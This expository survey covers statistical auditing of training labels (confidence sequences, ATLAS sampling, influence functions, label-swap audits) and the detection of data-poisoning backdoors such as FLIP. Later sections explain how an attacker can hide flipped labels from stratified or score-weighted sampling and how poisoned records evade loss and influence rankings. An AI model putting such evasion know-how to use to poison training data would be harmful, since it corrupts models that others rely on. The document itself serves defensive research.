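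An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size, fixed in advance. If auditors recompute it after every check and stop when it looks narrow enough, it has many chances to miss. In an experiment, Lin and colleagues used a statistical model to produce nominal 95.5% intervals for the diversity score of the Kenyan wildlife records, and updated them every 25 checks. The interval at the stopping point contained the true score in 96 of 100 simulated audits, but every interval up to that point contained it in only 71. With uniform sampling, the second figure was 53.

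A **confidence sequence** avoids this. It gives an interval after each check, and the chance that any of these intervals excludes the true value is at most a chosen α. Auditors can therefore look at the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

One way to build the interval is by betting. For each candidate value m of the quantity they want to estimate, the auditors track an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against m. Check number t produces an estimate Z<sub>t</sub> that is right on average, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z<sub>t</sub> − m), where the auditors fix the stake λ before they see the result. If m is the true value, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If m is wrong, suitable bets against it tend to increase the gambler's wealth. The auditors therefore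 discard any m whose gambler has reached a wealth of c, and the remaining values form the interval.

Shekhar and colleagues propose two rules for drawing transactions. The first samples by reported value alone. The second samples by reported value multiplied by a score that predicts the misstatement, which could come from an AI system that reads the receipts. If the score were perfect, every draw would give the same corrected result and the variance would be zero. In their simulations, scores within 10% of the truth clearly reduced the number of checks. But the second rule requires a known limit on the ratio between the score and the truth. Without one, they recommend sampling by value and using the scores only to adjust the estimate, with a weight that shrinks if the scores turn out to be useless.

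### ATLAS

Lin and colleagues' ATLAS method combines these parts for labelled data. The auditors form strata by submitted label and can split them further by information such as the camera station. They then repeat the following steps, checking one record each time.

1. For each stratum, predict how an expert would relabel the unchecked records. The error-rate experiments start from a 50% chance of error everywhere and update it using only the records checked so far. Combine the known results with the predictions into a predicted score for the whole dataset, θ.
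2. Choose a stratum at random. With M<sub>g</sub> unchecked records in stratum g and a predicted standard deviation of σ<sub>g</sub>, its probability is π<sub>g</sub> = ε × M<sub>g</sub>/ΣM<sub>j</sub> + (1 − ε) × M<sub>g</sub>σ<sub>g</sub>/ΣM<sub>j</sub>σ<sub>j</sub>. This is Neyman allocation mixed with a uniform share ε, which was 30% in these experiments.
3. Draw one unchecked record uniformly from that stratum and have an expert supply its true label.
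4. Correct the predicted score: Z = θ + M<sub>g</sub>/(Nπ<sub>g</sub>) × (observed result − predicted result).
5. Use Z to update the bets against every candidate value, and discard a value when the wealth of either of its two gamblers, one betting that the truth is higher and one that it is lower, reaches 2/α.
6. Stop if the remaining interval is narrow enough. Otherwise, start again with the new information.

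Step 4 corrects the prediction by applying inverse-probability weighting to its error. In the two-stratum example, the predicted error rate is 4.8%, and the first check falls in the easy stratum with probability 0.59. If the checked record is right, Z is 3.4%. If it is wrong, Z is 139%, which is impossible as an error rate but gives the unlikely error its correct weight. Over all possible draws, Z averages exactly 4.8%.

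Now suppose someone has flipped another 100 labels in the easy stratum, raising its error rate from 1% to 1.25%. The auditors' prediction is still 4.8%, but Z now averages 5.0%, the new true rate. Bad predictions make individual values of Z noisier but do not bias their average.

### Checks needed for an error rate

Lin and colleagues tested the method on datasets whose corrected labels they already had, revealing a label only when the procedure asked for it. They counted how many checks it took to know the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. Besides the 33,403 Kenyan records, they used three public datasets:

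- CIFAR-10N, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from ordinary human annotators
- ReImageNet, which has 30,908 ImageNet pictures with revised labels
- CleanCoNLL, which has 301,353 words of news text, each with a tag that says whether it belongs to a name

The table gives the median over 100 simulated audits.

| Method and choice of records | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
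| ATLAS, Neyman allocation with a uniform share | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS, uniform | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, in proportion to suspected error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, uniform, with scores only adjusting the estimate | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| An older confidence sequence, uniform | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |

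Choosing the records well saved 26% of the checks on the Kenyan data and 19% on CIFAR-10N, but only 9% and 4% on the other two. Strata help when they differ in how uncertain they are, and there is little to gain when they do not. Most of the improvement over the older method came from elsewhere. On the Kenyan data, the number of checks fell from 4,021 to 814 with uniform sampling in both cases, because ATLAS uses predictions to reduce the noise and sizes its bets by the variation it observes. (The CIFAR-10N figures also leave out the cost of two extra annotations per picture, which Lin and colleagues used to form the strata.)

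A quarter of the audits behind the figure of 233 on CleanCoNLL failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. With ATLAS, all the audits reached the target.

Sampling in proportion to suspected error did badly for reasons the theory predicts. Shekhar and colleagues intended the rule for scores that stay within a known ratio of the truth. A label is either right or wrong, so its true value is 0 or 1, and a prediction such as 0.2 cannot be close to both. An error found where the auditors expected almost none carries a very large weight, and they have to keep every bet small enough to survive that possibility. The comparison therefore shows that the rule suits yes-or-no labels poorly, but it is little evidence of the rule's value for auditing invoices.

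ATLAS's savings also depend on reasonable predictions. Scaling up the log-odds of the predicted errors makes the predictions more confident without changing their order. On the Kenyan data, doubling the log-odds cut the saving from 26% to 8%, and quadrupling them made the method 43% slower than uniform sampling.

### Labels that matter more than others

Some errors barely affect the result people want from a dataset. ATLAS can allow for this by replacing the error rate with another score and computing each stratum's standard deviation from its records' possible contributions to that score.

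The Kenyan diversity score is based on Shannon entropy, which is high when many species are present in similar numbers. The auditors approximate it by letting each record contribute log(1/p), where p is the current estimate of its species' share of the records. A record of a species that makes up half the dataset contributes 0.7, and one of a species that makes up a thousandth contributes 6.9. The auditors therefore assign more checks to a stratum where labels might confuse a common species with a very rare one than to a stratum where they might confuse two common ones. This approximation gives the upper end of the interval. To set the lower end, the auditors have to rule out every lower-scoring mix of species that is consistent with their checks so far.

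Lin and colleagues compared this with a version that prioritised records whose true label was hard to predict, whatever its effect on the score.

| Target | Effect on the score | Uncertainty only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan diversity score, within 5% | 1,625 | 1,913 | 2,550 |
| CIFAR-10N accuracy of the three least reliable labels, within 5% | 3,850 | 6,188 | 6,550 |
| ReImageNet F1 score for human-made objects, within 2 points | 2,250 | 3,363 | 7,638 |
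| CleanCoNLL F1 score for names, within 2 points | 2,638 | 2,800 | over 10,000 |

An F1 score combines the share of a category's items that the labels identify with the share of those labels that are right. The gains over uniform sampling are much larger for a score like F1 than for the plain error rate, because it can depend on a small part of the dataset that uniform sampling seldom reaches. For training data, the natural score would be a record's influence on the trained model, which is harder to estimate.

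### When somebody has aimed the errors

An error rate is useful to someone about to train a model only if the number of errors is a fair guide to the damage. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) provides some evidence that it can be when nobody has aimed the errors. The paper studies a training method that requests labels for the examples on which a model's predictions are least certain. Such examples are often hard for people too, so the method may collect more wrong labels than random selection would. Those labels may also do more harm because they lie near the boundary between the classes.

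To separate these effects, Uy simulated annotators who made more mistakes on hard examples. The comparison runs scattered errors at random, at a rate equal to the average share of wrong labels the method had collected. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Uy found no evidence that errors on hard examples did more harm than the same share of random errors. On one dataset, they did slightly less harm at two of the eight noise rates. The study used simple classifiers on three datasets of numerical measurements, and its lack of evidence for a difference does not show that it never matters which examples are mislabeled.

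The location of errors does matter when there is an attacker, as the FLIP experiments showed. The confidence sequence still holds, provided the labels are fixed before the draw and the experts' verdicts are right. Its guarantee covers every possible labelling of the dataset, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the sampling rule, because the only randomness in the calculation comes from the auditors' draw. Shekhar and colleagues point out that even someone who knew every misstatement in a company's books would have to reveal them in a random order to convince a sceptic early, since a hand-picked selection proves nothing about the rest.

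However, an attacker who distorts the predictions can waste the auditors' checks. Lin and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing the learned ranking of the strata throughout the audit, so that the most uncertain strata looked the safest. The median number of checks needed to reach the target rose to 4,441, compared with 1,775 under uniform sampling with the same bad predictions, and 35 of 100 audits did not reach the target within 5,000 checks. Reversing the ranking for only the first 100 checks still made the audit 17% slower than uniform sampling. The intervals still contained the true error rate throughout 99 of the 100 fully reversed audits.

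A correct interval can also be too wide to reveal an attack. The 500 well-chosen flips that produced a fairly reliable backdoor in FLIP add only one percentage point to the error rate, so an interval of plus or minus two points would look much the same with or without them.

The auditors might still notice the attack by coming across one of the flipped labels, and their chance of doing so depends heavily on the sampling design. Suppose an attacker hides 100 flips in the easy stratum of the earlier example, where the auditors expect few errors. The table shows how each design performs with 1,000 checks. The standard errors assume that the predictions were right before the attack.

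| Design | Checks in easy / hard stratum | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of checking at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 800 / 200 on average | 0.68 | 87% |
| Proportional stratification | 800 / 200 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Neyman allocation | 499 / 501 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Neyman allocation with a 30% uniform share | 589 / 411 | 0.51 | 77% |
| In proportion to suspected error | 167 / 833 | 0.68 | 34% |

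Proportional stratification improves the estimate without making detection worse, because it leaves every inclusion probability unchanged. Neyman allocation improves precision further by sampling less from strata where the auditor expects few errors. An attacker who knows this can hide about 160 flips in the easy stratum with the same risk of detection as 100 flips under uniform sampling. Sampling in proportion to suspected error loses most of the detection probability without improving precision.

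An attacker who ignores the audit may put the flips in the hard stratum instead, as the dog-to-cat version of the FLIP attack would probably do. Neyman allocation then has a 99% chance of checking at least one of the 100 flips. But the auditors would find about five flips among 100 ordinary mistakes, and might not recognise them as an attack. If the flips were in the easy stratum, the auditors would find only one on average, but among only about five ordinary mistakes.

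Weighting records by value or by their effect on a score can leave larger gaps. If auditors draw documents in proportion to length, a poisoned document half as long as the average has half the average chance of selection. In one of Lin and colleagues' synthetic tests, only four of 20 classes could affect the score, and the design assigned no checks to the other 16. That is right for estimating that score, but an attacker could flip every label in those 16 classes without any risk of detection.

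Auditors can limit this weakness by reserving part of the budget for uniform sampling. In the two-stratum example, a uniform share of 30% barely changes the standard error and raises the chance of checking a flip from 72% to 77%. If auditors draw 300 of the 1,000 checks uniformly from the 50,000 records, they also have at least a 45% chance of checking one of 100 flips, regardless of the predictions or where the attacker put the flips.

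## Ranking records by their influence on the model

The records most worth checking before training are those that would change the model most if they were wrong. We can measure a record's effect directly by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. Doing this for each of N records would take N rounds of training, which is impractical for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect of each removal from one trained model.

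### The influence formula

Let β be the model's parameters and L(z, β) its loss on record z, which is high when the model's answer is far from the record's label. Training searches for the β with the lowest average loss over all N records. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a statistical technique from the 1970s to estimate how the trained model would change if one record counted slightly more in that average.

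At the trained β, the slope of the average loss is zero. Extra weight ε on record z adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. The parameters then move by some amount Δ to a new minimum, where the slopes cancel again:

ε∇L(z) + HΔ ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, makes the movement small in directions where the loss on the other records would rise steeply and large in directions where it would rise little.

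To find the effect on a test record z′, multiply the movement by the gradient of the loss on z′. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of z on z′ is

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z),

where T turns the column of numbers into a row, so that the result is a single number. If it is positive, giving z more weight raises the loss on z′, so z is harmful to the model's answer there. Removing z lowers its weight by 1/N, so the loss on z′ should change by about −I(z, z′)/N.

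A record's self-influence, I(z, z), is its influence on its own loss. Giving a record more weight always lowers its own loss, so I(z, z) is never positive, and auditors rank records by its absolute value, ∇L(z)<sup>T</sup>H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(z). Dividing this value by N gives roughly how much the loss on the record would rise if the model had trained without it. Records with wrong labels tend to score high because little else in the dataset supports those labels.

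A cheaper method, TracIn, avoids the Hessian by following the model through training. Each training step on z moves the parameters against ∇L(z) by a distance set by the learning rate η. The step therefore lowers the loss on z′ by about η times the product of the two gradients. Summing over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, gives

T(z, z′) = Σ η<sub>t</sub> ∇L(z′, β<sub>t</sub>)<sup>T</sup>∇L(z, β<sub>t</sub>),

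where β<sub>t</sub> are the parameters at checkpoint t. (The version in Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, also divides each term by the number of records in the training step.) The sign is the reverse of the one above, so a positive value means that z helped. A record's self-influence is then the sum of its squared gradient lengths, each multiplied by the learning rate.

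### Four parcels and one wrong price

Suppose a model predicts the price of sending a parcel as β dollars per kilogram. Four parcels weigh 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg, and the true price is $2 per kilogram, but someone has recorded $11 instead of $6 for the 3 kg parcel. The best fit is β = 2.5 when the loss is half the squared error. The auditors also have one trusted record outside the training set, a 2 kg parcel that cost $4.

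| Parcel | Recorded price | Predicted price | Loss | Self-influence | Influence on the trusted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | $2 | $2.50 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.1 |
| 2 kg | $4 | $5.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 kg | $11 | $7.50 | 6.1 | 14.7 | +2.8 |
| 4 kg | $8 | $10.00 | 2.0 | 8.5 | −2.1 |

For this model, a record's gradient is minus its weight times its error, which is −3 × 3.5 = −10.5 for the wrong record. H is the average squared weight, (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5. The wrong record's self-influence is 10.5²/7.5 = 14.7. The trusted record's gradient is −2 × (4 − 5) = 2, so the wrong record's influence on it is −2 × (−10.5)/7.5 = +2.8.

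Self-influence ranks the wrong record first, but the correct 4 kg record is a fairly close second because the wrong price has pulled the line away from it and heavy parcels strongly affect the slope. Influence on the trusted record separates the two clearly, because it is positive only for the wrong record.

The formula predicts that removing the wrong record would lower β by 10.5/(4 × 7.5) = 0.35, to 2.15, but refitting gives exactly 2. The estimate is poor because it keeps H fixed, although the removed record accounts for 9 of the 30 units in the sum of squared weights. Removing one record from tens of thousands usually changes H very little. When Koh and Liang fitted a simple linear classifier to 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single records closely matched the effects of retraining.

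### Suspicion and harm

People use influence both as a sign that a record is wrong and as a measure of the harm it does if it is wrong. These two uses can rank records differently. If the $5 mistake had been on the 1 kg parcel, the loss on that record would have been 11.7 instead of 6.1, making the mistake easier to see. But it would have done only a third of the damage, moving β to 2.17. The record's self-influence would have been only 3.1, because self-influence depends on both how badly a record fits and how much it can move the model.

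Nor does influence under the current label show how much harm a wrong label would do. If all four prices are correct, the line fits perfectly and every influence is zero. Yet a $5 error on the 4 kg parcel would move β by 0.67, and the same error on the 1 kg parcel would move it by 0.17. To estimate the harm in advance, auditors have to compare the record's gradient under its current label with its gradient under a plausible alternative. Koh and Liang give the formula for such a replacement, which moves the parameters by about

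−(1/N) H<sup>−1</sup> [∇L(z with the other label) − ∇L(z)].

Auditors who want to protect the model should therefore rank records by this harm multiplied by the chance that the record is wrong. Most experiments instead rank records by their influence under their existing labels and count the errors near the top. This mainly tests how well influence identifies errors.

Koh and Liang offer evidence that a single record can do a lot of harm. They used influence to design changes, too small to see, to the training images of a classifier that told dogs from fish. For each of 591 test images, they altered one of the 1,800 training images, which reversed the model's answer in 335 cases. Altering ten reversed all but one. Ambiguous and mislabelled training images made effective targets because the model's confidence on them was already low. The dataset was small, and only the last layer of the network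 was trainable. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to be harder with more training data.

### Labels flipped at random

The standard test of whether influence is a sign of error comes from the same 2017 paper. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a simple linear classifier. They then simulated a person checking the emails and correcting any wrong labels, with the emails ordered by self-influence, by training loss or at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips. Ordering by self-influence repaired the dataset with the fewest checks.

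Later tests also went well on MNIST, the usual dataset of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 small training images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original images by self-influence without adding any errors, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, in *f-INE* (2025), mislabelled 20% of the images and compared several methods by how many wrong labels they ranked near the top. On average, their new method did 3.83% better than influence functions and 0.05% better than TracIn. On data this easy, the choice between the established methods seems to matter little.

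In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) scored training records by their influence on test images that the model had misclassified. They kept only the fours and nines from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. At one cutoff, the score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and 0.40% of the others. That is roughly 1,070 flipped records and 42 correct ones, so about 96% of human checks on the flagged records would find a wrong label. An attacker might also flip labels in only one direction, but the researchers chose which nines to relabel at random.

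On chest X-rays the separation was much weaker. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs. Of the ten training images ranked most harmful for one misclassified scan, three had flipped labels. They consider this better than chance, but if a fifth of all the training labels had been wrong, ten random images would contain at least three wrong ones about a third of the time. The network had 11 million parameters, and they computed the Hessian only for its last layer, which they think may have made the scores less reliable.

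Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of turning TracIn scores into a ranking, on three image and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was the best at finding labels flipped uniformly at random, and it worked well when more than 10% of labels were wrong, a much higher rate than the 3.3% average in widely used benchmarks. None of the four found anomalous inputs, such as pictures of clothing among the handwritten digits. The experiments did not include deliberate attacks, but this failure suggests that the rankings may also miss poison that changes only a record's features and not its label.

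### Preference data and the choice of trusted records

Artificially flipped labels are probably easier to find than the mistakes people make. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for human mistakes in preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two answers from a language model and a human judgement of which is better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which later scores an assistant's answers during its training.

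Min and colleagues suspected that annotators favoured long answers. They therefore collected 2,629 trusted records in which the better answer was helpful and short, and ranked the training records by how much they raised the reward model's loss on that set. People then reviewed the 100 most harmful records and 100 random ones from a public dataset:

| Records checked | Wrong preference | Correct preference | Tie |
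|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Checkers found 3.6 times as many errors among the top-ranked records as in a random sample of the same size. The difference in error rate, 34 percentage points, has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the random sample, the error rate of the whole dataset is 13%, give or take about 7 points.

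The method finds the kind of error that the trusted records expose. In a controlled test, Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 records to favour longer answers. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong record scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Influence scores reached an AUC of 0.8. When they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour flattering answers and used trusted records without flattery, influence scores reached 0.711. Other scores, based on the model's confidence or on distance from the trusted records, reached about 0.6.

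As few as 50 trusted records were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted records from a different preference dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. Suitable records are hard to collect when auditors know nothing about the fault they are looking for, because they must suspect a particular bias before they can collect records free of it.

When auditors sum a record's influence over many trusted records, the total can be near zero if the record helps on some and harms on others, as Myrtakis and colleagues point out. Summing absolute values prevents this, but then the score no longer shows whether a record helps or harms. Self-influence needs no trusted records, which is its main practical advantage.

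### When the model has learned the wrong labels

A large network trained for long enough will learn its wrong labels. Its loss on those records becomes small, which shrinks their gradients and their self-influence. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (preliminary version, November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained two kinds of image network until the models predicted 99–100% of their wrong labels, then compared several scores on the same records.

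The table shows AUCs for one of the networks on CIFAR-10N, which has several sets of human labels for the same photographs. These columns use the cleanest and noisiest sets that Li and colleagues tested.

| Score | 9% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.880 | 0.757 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.881 | 0.747 |
| Label-swap audit, final model | 0.958 | 0.965 |
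| TracIn over five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.934 |
| Loss after two rounds of training | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Label-swap audit after two rounds | 0.991 | 0.992 |

In the final model, self-influence ranked records no better than the loss, which takes much less computation. This differs from the 2017 spam result, but the comparison is not exact. Li and colleagues used TracIn with one checkpoint, a form of self-influence that leaves out the Hessian, and their networks had learned almost every wrong label.

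The best buy in the table is the loss after two rounds of training. Auditors who train the model themselves can save an early checkpoint and rank records by its loss, without computing any influence at all. The harder case is a finished model that arrives with its training data but no checkpoints, and this is the case the label-swap audit addresses. It works as follows:

1. Compute each record's gradient over part of the network, take the absolute value of every entry and divide by their sum. The result, called the allocation, shows where the record would change the network and ignores how strongly.
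2. Average the allocations of all records with the same label to get a typical allocation for each class.
3. Find the other class whose typical allocation is most similar to the record's own, and compute the record's allocation again with that class as its label.
4. Flag the record if the new allocation fits the new class better than the old one fitted the old class. The fit is the similarity to the class in question minus the similarity to the closest other class.

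When a model learns to fit a wrong label, the record's gradient shrinks but keeps much of its distribution across the network. An image of a cat labelled "dog" still activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, and the distribution of its gradient looks more typical when the label is corrected to "cat".

On the cleaner CIFAR-10N labels, the audit flagged 5.2% of the training set, or about 2,600 records. Checking them would have found about 2,430 wrong labels (93.3% of the records checked), compared with 1,890 (72.6%) for the same number of records with the highest final loss and 230 (about 9%) for a random selection. The audit missed nearly half of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it found 28% of the errors between closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of the others.

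The results on text were worse. Across nine combinations of language model and dataset, the mean AUC was 0.723 for the label-swap audit, 0.556 for self-influence and 0.760 for TracIn. In one case, self-influence fell to 0.474, slightly worse than random order. An auditor who ranks records by final-model self-influence on a fully fine-tuned language model could therefore use most of the ranked budget to check a nearly random sample that lacks the guarantees of a truly random one.

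Removing the flagged records and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random records changed it by less than two points. The gain was largest, at up to 47 points, where 60% of the labels were randomly wrong. The experiments covered human mistakes, web labels and artificial noise. The flagged errors in them reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor may barely affect.

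### Computing time and unstable scores

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes a number of operations proportional to p³. The Hessian for the 11-million-parameter network in the X-ray experiment would have 121 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix. They approximated H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(z′) for one test record through repeated calculations that require much less computation, then multiplied the result by every training gradient. This shortcut saves much less computation for self-influence, because each record is its own test record and needs a separate approximation.

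Later methods simplify the Hessian or compress the gradients. Min and colleagues reduced each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 preference records took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. An earlier method needed 28.8 hours for the same job. The label-swap audit took 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images, but 16 minutes for 5,000 news articles with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. These methods take little time compared with human inspection of the same records, but they would be harder to run on a pretraining corpus with hundreds of millions of documents.

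Accuracy is a more serious problem than computation. The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its single lowest point, but deep networks do not have bowl-shaped losses. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a network that violated the assumption, but it had only 2,616 parameters. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (Koh, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies in which predictions no longer matched the results of retraining for deeper models and larger datasets. It also reports that estimating the Hessian from a small random subset of records, a common way to save time, gives inconsistent scores.

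The scores also vary with randomness in training. Panda and colleagues compared estimates from training runs that differed only in the order of the data. In one comparison, the estimated influence was 8.65 with one order and 3.42 with another. On a consistency measure where 1 is ideal, influence functions scored 0.567, TracIn scored 0.564, and the researchers' own method scored 0.938. Their method treats a record as influential only if the effect of removing it would stand out from the variation caused by randomness in training.

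An unstable score can still be useful if the incorrect records stay near the top of the ranking, as they evidently did in the MNIST experiments. But a record's exact rank means little, and auditors who can check only a few records may find quite different ones after retraining the same model. Averaging the scores over several training runs should help, though it requires training the model several times.

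### Records that act together

Influence describes the effect of removing one record, but auditors usually want to know the effect of removing many. The simplest approach is to add up the individual influences. Zhu and Cangelosi tested this by training models on 100 random halves of a dataset and predicting each model's output from the summed influences of the records in its half. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, was 0.50 on MNIST and 0.43 on a dataset of food photographs. Some of this weakness may come from the randomness of training or the approximate Hessian, but some of it arises because the effect of removing records together is not the sum of their individual effects.

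The parcel example shows how this can mislead a ranking. Suppose the wrong record, 3 kg at $11, appears twice, which raises the fitted β to 2.77. Removing either copy lowers β by 0.27, so we might expect removing both to lower it by 0.54, but it falls by 0.77. Removing one copy at a time understates the influence of each because the remaining copy still raises β.

The self-influence of each wrong record falls from 14.7 to 8.4, while that of the correct 4 kg record rises from 8.5 to 19.4. An auditor with one check would now use it on a correct record, whether ranking by self-influence or by loss. The trusted 2 kg parcel would still expose both copies, because only they have a positive influence on it. An attacker's records can support one another in the same way, and trusted records without the trigger may not reveal a backdoor.

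## How poisoned records escape a ranking

Auditors usually compute self-influence and loss with a model trained on the records they want to judge. As the previous section showed, wrong labels stand out less once the model has learned them. Auditors can largely avoid this problem by computing the score in a feature space built without the labels. But an attacker who knows the score can still evade it by using only records that score low.

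### Scores from a model that has learned the poison

Influence scores had done badly at finding deliberately poisoned records before anyone isolated the reason. In an experiment with 20 poisoned records in CIFAR-10, *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) found only two of them among the 190 records with the highest influence. Even when the researchers removed one record at a time and retrained the model, many poisoned records had effects almost as small as those of correct ones, probably because the remaining poisoned records kept the poison working. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also reports that standard influence functions failed to identify poisoned records in deep networks, even when the calculation started from a test input that the poison had affected.

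Those results do not show whether the problem is the score or the model it relies on. Dey and Islam separated the two in experiments on FLIP, the attack that flips 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10. They kept the labels and the test the same and changed only the feature space. Their evidence comes from a single preprint covering one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and four pairs of classes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other data.

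For each image, their neighbour test finds the 20 most similar images in the feature space and calculates the share whose labels differ from its own. A dog labelled "cat" that sits among correctly labelled dogs scores close to 1. Dey and Islam ran this test in three kinds of feature space:

- the last hidden layer of a network trained on the poisoned labels
- the same layer of the same kind of network trained on the correct labels, which serves only as a control, since nobody with correct labels needs an audit
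- the output of DINOv2, a public image encoder that its developers trained without labels

They compared the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), called AUC in the previous section. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped record ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. CIFAR-10 has 48,500 correct records after the attack, so on average (1 − AUROC) × 48,500 correct records rank above a flipped one.

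The table gives the neighbour test's results when the attack relabelled dogs as cats.

| Feature space | AUROC | Correct records ranked above a flipped one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 22,000 |
| Public encoder | 0.967 | 1,600 |
| Network trained on correct labels (control) | 0.995 | 240 |

The neighbour test was barely better than a random order in the poisoned network's feature space. The control, a network of the same design trained with correct labels, gave the best result of the three. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that networks of this kind make poor feature spaces for finding wrong labels.

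The damage happens because training rearranges the feature space until the labels fit. Dey and Islam point to a plot by Jha and colleagues in which the flipped images drift towards the attacker's class during training. By the end, a dog labelled "cat" has neighbours that are also labelled "cat", so the test does not flag it. Changing the test does not help much. The prototype score, which compares an image with the average image of each class, had an AUROC of only 0.511 in the same space.

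The poisoned model's features are still useful for some tests. Activation clustering, an older defence, splits the images that share a label into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect, regardless of how well the label fits. Within the records labelled "cat", it reached an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features. On the public encoder's features it reached only 0.122, ranking most flips as *less* suspicious than the real cats. The method needs the group structure that the poisoned model forms while learning the backdoor, which a public encoder would not be expected to form. Dey and Islam therefore limit their advice to scores that compare a record with its assigned label.

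In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) give a second example of a feature space learned without the suspect data. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and used it to look for poisoned images in CIFAR-10, comparing each image with a small set that experts had already verified as clean or poisoned. The attacks changed the images but left the labels correct. For the three attacks without a trigger, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. However, it needs verified examples of the poison, so someone must already have found some. The attacks they tested also predate the method, so they were not designed to evade it.

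A public encoder is less useful for subjects that its training data barely covers. DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10, and a simple neighbour vote on its features classifies CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy. Dey and Islam warn that medical scans or satellite images may not form such clear neighbourhoods, but they did not test any. Auditors could easily check how often neighbours share a label in their own dataset. If neighbours rarely do, the neighbour test will be of little use for finding poisoned records.

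### From rankings to human checks

Dey and Islam deleted suspicious records automatically and counted how many correct images they lost. If people inspect the records instead, the correct images are kept, but each one uses up a check. Adding the flips to the correct images gives the number of checks an auditor would need. The table shows this number for finding 90% of the flips (1,350), assuming the inspector recognises every wrong label.

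| Order of checking | Trucks labelled "deer" | Dogs labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype score, public encoder | 1,419 | 3,432 |
| SPECTRE, poisoned model | 10,000 | over 25,000 |
| Activation clustering, poisoned model | 10,000 | 25,001 |
| Loss, poisoned model | about 15,700 | about 30,700 |
| Uniform random order | about 45,000 | about 45,000 |

SPECTRE is a statistical method that looks for unusual variation within each class, and Jha and colleagues recommended it as a defense against their own attack. The figure of 10,000 slightly overstates how many records it needed, because those records contained 1,445 flips, more than the target. On the dog pictures, SPECTRE had found only 84.9% of the flips after half of every class was checked.

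If a label takes ten seconds to check, 1,419 checks take about four hours and 15,700 take about 44 hours. The loss ranking still beats a random order, but on the dog pictures an auditor using it has to check more than 60% of the dataset. The better ranking also takes less computing. Running the small encoder over all 50,000 images took 278 seconds and scoring them took a tenth of a second, whereas training the model that computes the losses took 56 minutes.

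The 90% mark is useful for comparing rankings, but auditors cannot tell when they have reached it, because they do not know how many flips there are. They can only watch the share of wrong labels fall as they move down the list. One automatic rule splits the scores into a high and a low group using only their distribution. Applied to a simpler version of the prototype score, the rule put 1,405 records from the truck attack in the high group, about 1,325 of them flips. For the dog attack, the high group had 1,630 records, about 1,060 of them flips, so an auditor who checked only that group would have missed about 440 flips.

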